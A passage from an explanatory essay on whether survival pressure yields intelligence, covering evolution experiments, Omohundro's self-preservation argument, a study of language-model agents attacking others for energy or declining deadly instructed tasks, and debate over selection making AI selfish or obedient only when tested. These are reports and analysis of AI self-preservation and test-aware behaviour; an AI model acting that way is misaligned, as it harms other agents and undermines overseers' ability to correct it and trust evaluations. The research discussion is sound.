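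If the hypothesis is right, survival drives would be a route to intelligence, not an alternative to it. But a bacterium also has to eat, and it does so without planning. Hunger calls for planning only in an animal that can carry nuts and lives where it must store them for winter and guard them from neighbours. The hypothesis allows for this because it is about agents in rich environments. It also assumes a powerful learner, but learning of any kind rarely evolved in Pontes and colleagues' experiments.

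TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless", because it rests on solutions that are only consistent with reward. An observer can usually think of some reward that an agent's behaviour would maximise. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that rewards inside the agent can explain existing observations but are hard to test.

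*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues that an agent that maximises a single number as its reward won't necessarily learn to balance conflicting aims, as animals and people have to. It adds that such an agent would be more dangerous even if it did become generally intelligent. The results from the hungry and thirsty agents partly support both sides. A single number was enough to balance food against water, but only when the penalty for thirst lay in a narrow range.

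### Life and death as the only score

Schmidgall and Hays (2021) made the most direct attempt to get intelligent behaviour from survival alone in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*. They took video games and simulated robots that other researchers use to test learning programs, removed the scores, and defined a way to die in each. Their organisms are small neural networks that live in a row of cells. At every step, each organism has a fixed chance of putting a mutated copy of itself into an empty neighbouring cell. If that chance is 1 in 100, an organism that lives for 100 steps gets one opportunity to reproduce on average, and one that lives for 1,500 steps gets fifteen.

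In the simplest task, an organism pushes a cart to balance a pole and dies when the pole falls. The first 200 organisms lasted about 100 steps on average. Soon after the 300th, one evolved that never dropped the pole, and its descendants filled all 32 cells. This took about a minute on an ordinary processor.

The video games had odder results, because staying alive is not the same as winning:

| Game | Cause of death | What evolved |
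|---|---|---|
| Pong | Losing a point | Holding the paddle still where the opponent returns the ball to the same spot forever |
| Boxing | Taking a single punch | Standing in a corner and punching, so that the opponent keeps backing away |
| Space Invaders | Losing the game or finishing it | Shooting every alien except one, then dodging its fire |

Holding a paddle in place takes less skill than playing Pong. As in Yaeger's early worlds, a crude trick was enough to survive, so there was no selection pressure for greater skill.

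Schmidgall and Hays then added hunger to some of the tasks. In BattleZone, a tank game, organisms that only had to stay alive avoided the other tanks and drove around aimlessly. When they had to destroy tanks to get energy, they evolved to dodge and return fire, and destroyed a median of 102 tanks over their five lives. That was close to many of the best scores Schmidgall and Hays could find for the game. In both versions, the organisms had the same kind of network and died when they ran out of lives. They became much more skilful when they needed skill to live longer, but according to premise 4, simulated worlds don't keep creating that need.

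A need for energy didn't always prevent shortcuts, though. A robot arm that got energy by touching a moving target evolved to spin rapidly, stretching and folding so that it swept over every place the target could be. Once movement used energy, arms evolved to reach for the target slowly and precisely.

Schmidgall and Hays conclude that survival without reward can produce "creative, meaningful, and intelligent behavior". The behavior does seem creative, but the experiments are a weak test of whether selection for survival builds intelligence. Giving a robot energy for running forward is close to rewarding it for running. The experiments also left out the two pressures behind premises 2 and 3. The researchers programmed the copying themselves, so no organism could gain by copying itself faster, and every network was the same size, so none could save energy by having a smaller one. The networks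 had connections that could carry memory, but the connection strengths didn't change during an organism's life, and no task required learning.

The researchers also mention that games with a lot of randomness and short lives were difficult, because a good organism could die by bad luck before it copied itself. In one walking task, populations kept improving and then collapsing. They became stable after the researchers mutated only one in ten offspring and left the rest as exact copies.

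### Survival as a means to other ends

An agent might also become intelligent first and acquire survival aims afterwards, as the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008. He wrote that unless their builders take care to prevent it, "AIs will have a strong drive toward self-preservation" (quoted in Boudry and Friederich, *The Selfish Machine?*).

A robot whose only goal is to deliver parcels can't deliver any once it is destroyed. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid being destroyed, and for similar reasons it may seek more battery power and spare parts. Staying in working order helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals could end up protecting themselves, even if they didn't evolve.

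Omohundro calls this a drive, but unlike hunger or fear, it lasts only as long as survival helps the robot make deliveries. If the robot could deliver its last parcel only by driving over a cliff, it would do so, whereas an animal with an inherited fear of heights would hesitate. The reasoning also requires planning, the fifth rung of the ladder, because the agent has to work out what would happen if it were destroyed. A copier in Tierra has no such aim, though its descendants survive very well.

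### Language models with energy to lose

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, looked for survival behaviour in agents that had not been told to survive. They used a world modelled on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. In their version, a language model controls each agent. An agent uses two units of energy to move, one to stay put and 150 to reproduce, and it dies if it runs out. The instructions set no goal. They list these rules and the available actions, which include sharing energy and killing another agent to take its energy.

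With plenty of food, agents run by GPT-4o mini gathered energy and reproduced, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. In a harsher test, the researchers put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. They repeated this test with one extra sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Trials with an attack, original instructions | Trials with an attack, "game" sentence added |
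|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| Five others | 0% | 0% |

One of the five others, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83 percent of trials under the original instructions.

In another test, an agent had instructions to fetch treasure to the north. When the way was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When the way led through poison described as deadly in the instructions, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied only a third of the time, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always did.

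All the rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition. If so, a gap as wide as GPT-4o's between the two sets of instructions would occur by chance about one time in twelve. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which they count among the larger models, never attacked. A model may have avoided the poison because a dead agent can't bring back treasure, which would be the kind of survival aim Omohundro described.

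Selection in the simulated world did not cause this behaviour, because parents and children ran on the same frozen model, as in *TerraLingua*. Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to the human writing on which the models were trained. People who write about food, danger and competition usually assume that staying alive matters, and a model that learns to predict such writing learns to continue it with the same assumption. On this account, the survival behaviour comes indirectly from natural selection on people.

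The effect of the "game" sentence on GPT-4o fits this explanation. The sentence changed what kind of story the instructions resembled but left the rules about energy and death the same. Masumori and Ikegami instead took the effect as a hint that the original attacks came from a genuine survival instinct. Replacing "energy", "die" and "kill" with invented words, while keeping the rules the same, would help to decide between these readings. If the agents still attacked when their supply ran low, they would be working out its value from the rules. If they stopped, the familiar words had probably prompted the attacks. The researchers removed "kill" in one test and got similar results, but the instructions still contained "attack".

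### Which kinds of selection favour selfishness

Developers also copy, change and discard AI systems, so some people expect natural selection to act on the systems themselves. Natural selection needs only individuals that vary, differences in how well they survive and multiply, and offspring that resemble their parents. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that AI systems in a competitive economy meet all three conditions. Selection usually favours selfish creatures, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as when it helps relatives or when others repay it. Hendrycks doubts that these circumstances will hold for AI systems more capable than people, so he expects such systems to become selfish and seek power.

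Boudry and Friederich reply that the three conditions are only a minimum, and that a process can meet them without much resembling natural evolution. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, which compares evolving populations along several dimensions. In the typical case, offspring inherit from one or two parents, and changes are small and undirected. AI developers, by contrast, borrow improvements from one another's systems, make large changes at once, and have some idea beforehand of what a change will do.

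Boudry and Friederich liken this to domestication. Breeders decide which animals reproduce and can choose the docile ones. Suppose a company runs 100 versions of an assistant and each month replaces the ten least obedient with copies of the ten most obedient. The versions vary, differ in success and resemble their parents, so all three conditions hold, and selection favours obedience. If the programs could instead copy themselves onto any computer they reached, selection would favour those hardest to delete. Boudry and Friederich accept that Hendrycks would be right about this second case, which they call "going feral", and that it could be very dangerous if the systems were superintelligent.

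Their reply is persuasive only about selection for traits the breeder can see. Some of Cicala and colleagues' polynomial solvers, for instance, saved steps only while being tested. A company that rewards obedience in its tests could end up with assistants that obey only when they detect a test. So selfish systems might spread under a breeder who wants docile ones, even if none of them has gone feral.

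In worlds with survival selection, no breeder chooses which agents reproduce, so the agents are like feral animals from the start. One should expect them to behave selfishly, which takes no more ability than the parasites in Tierra had.
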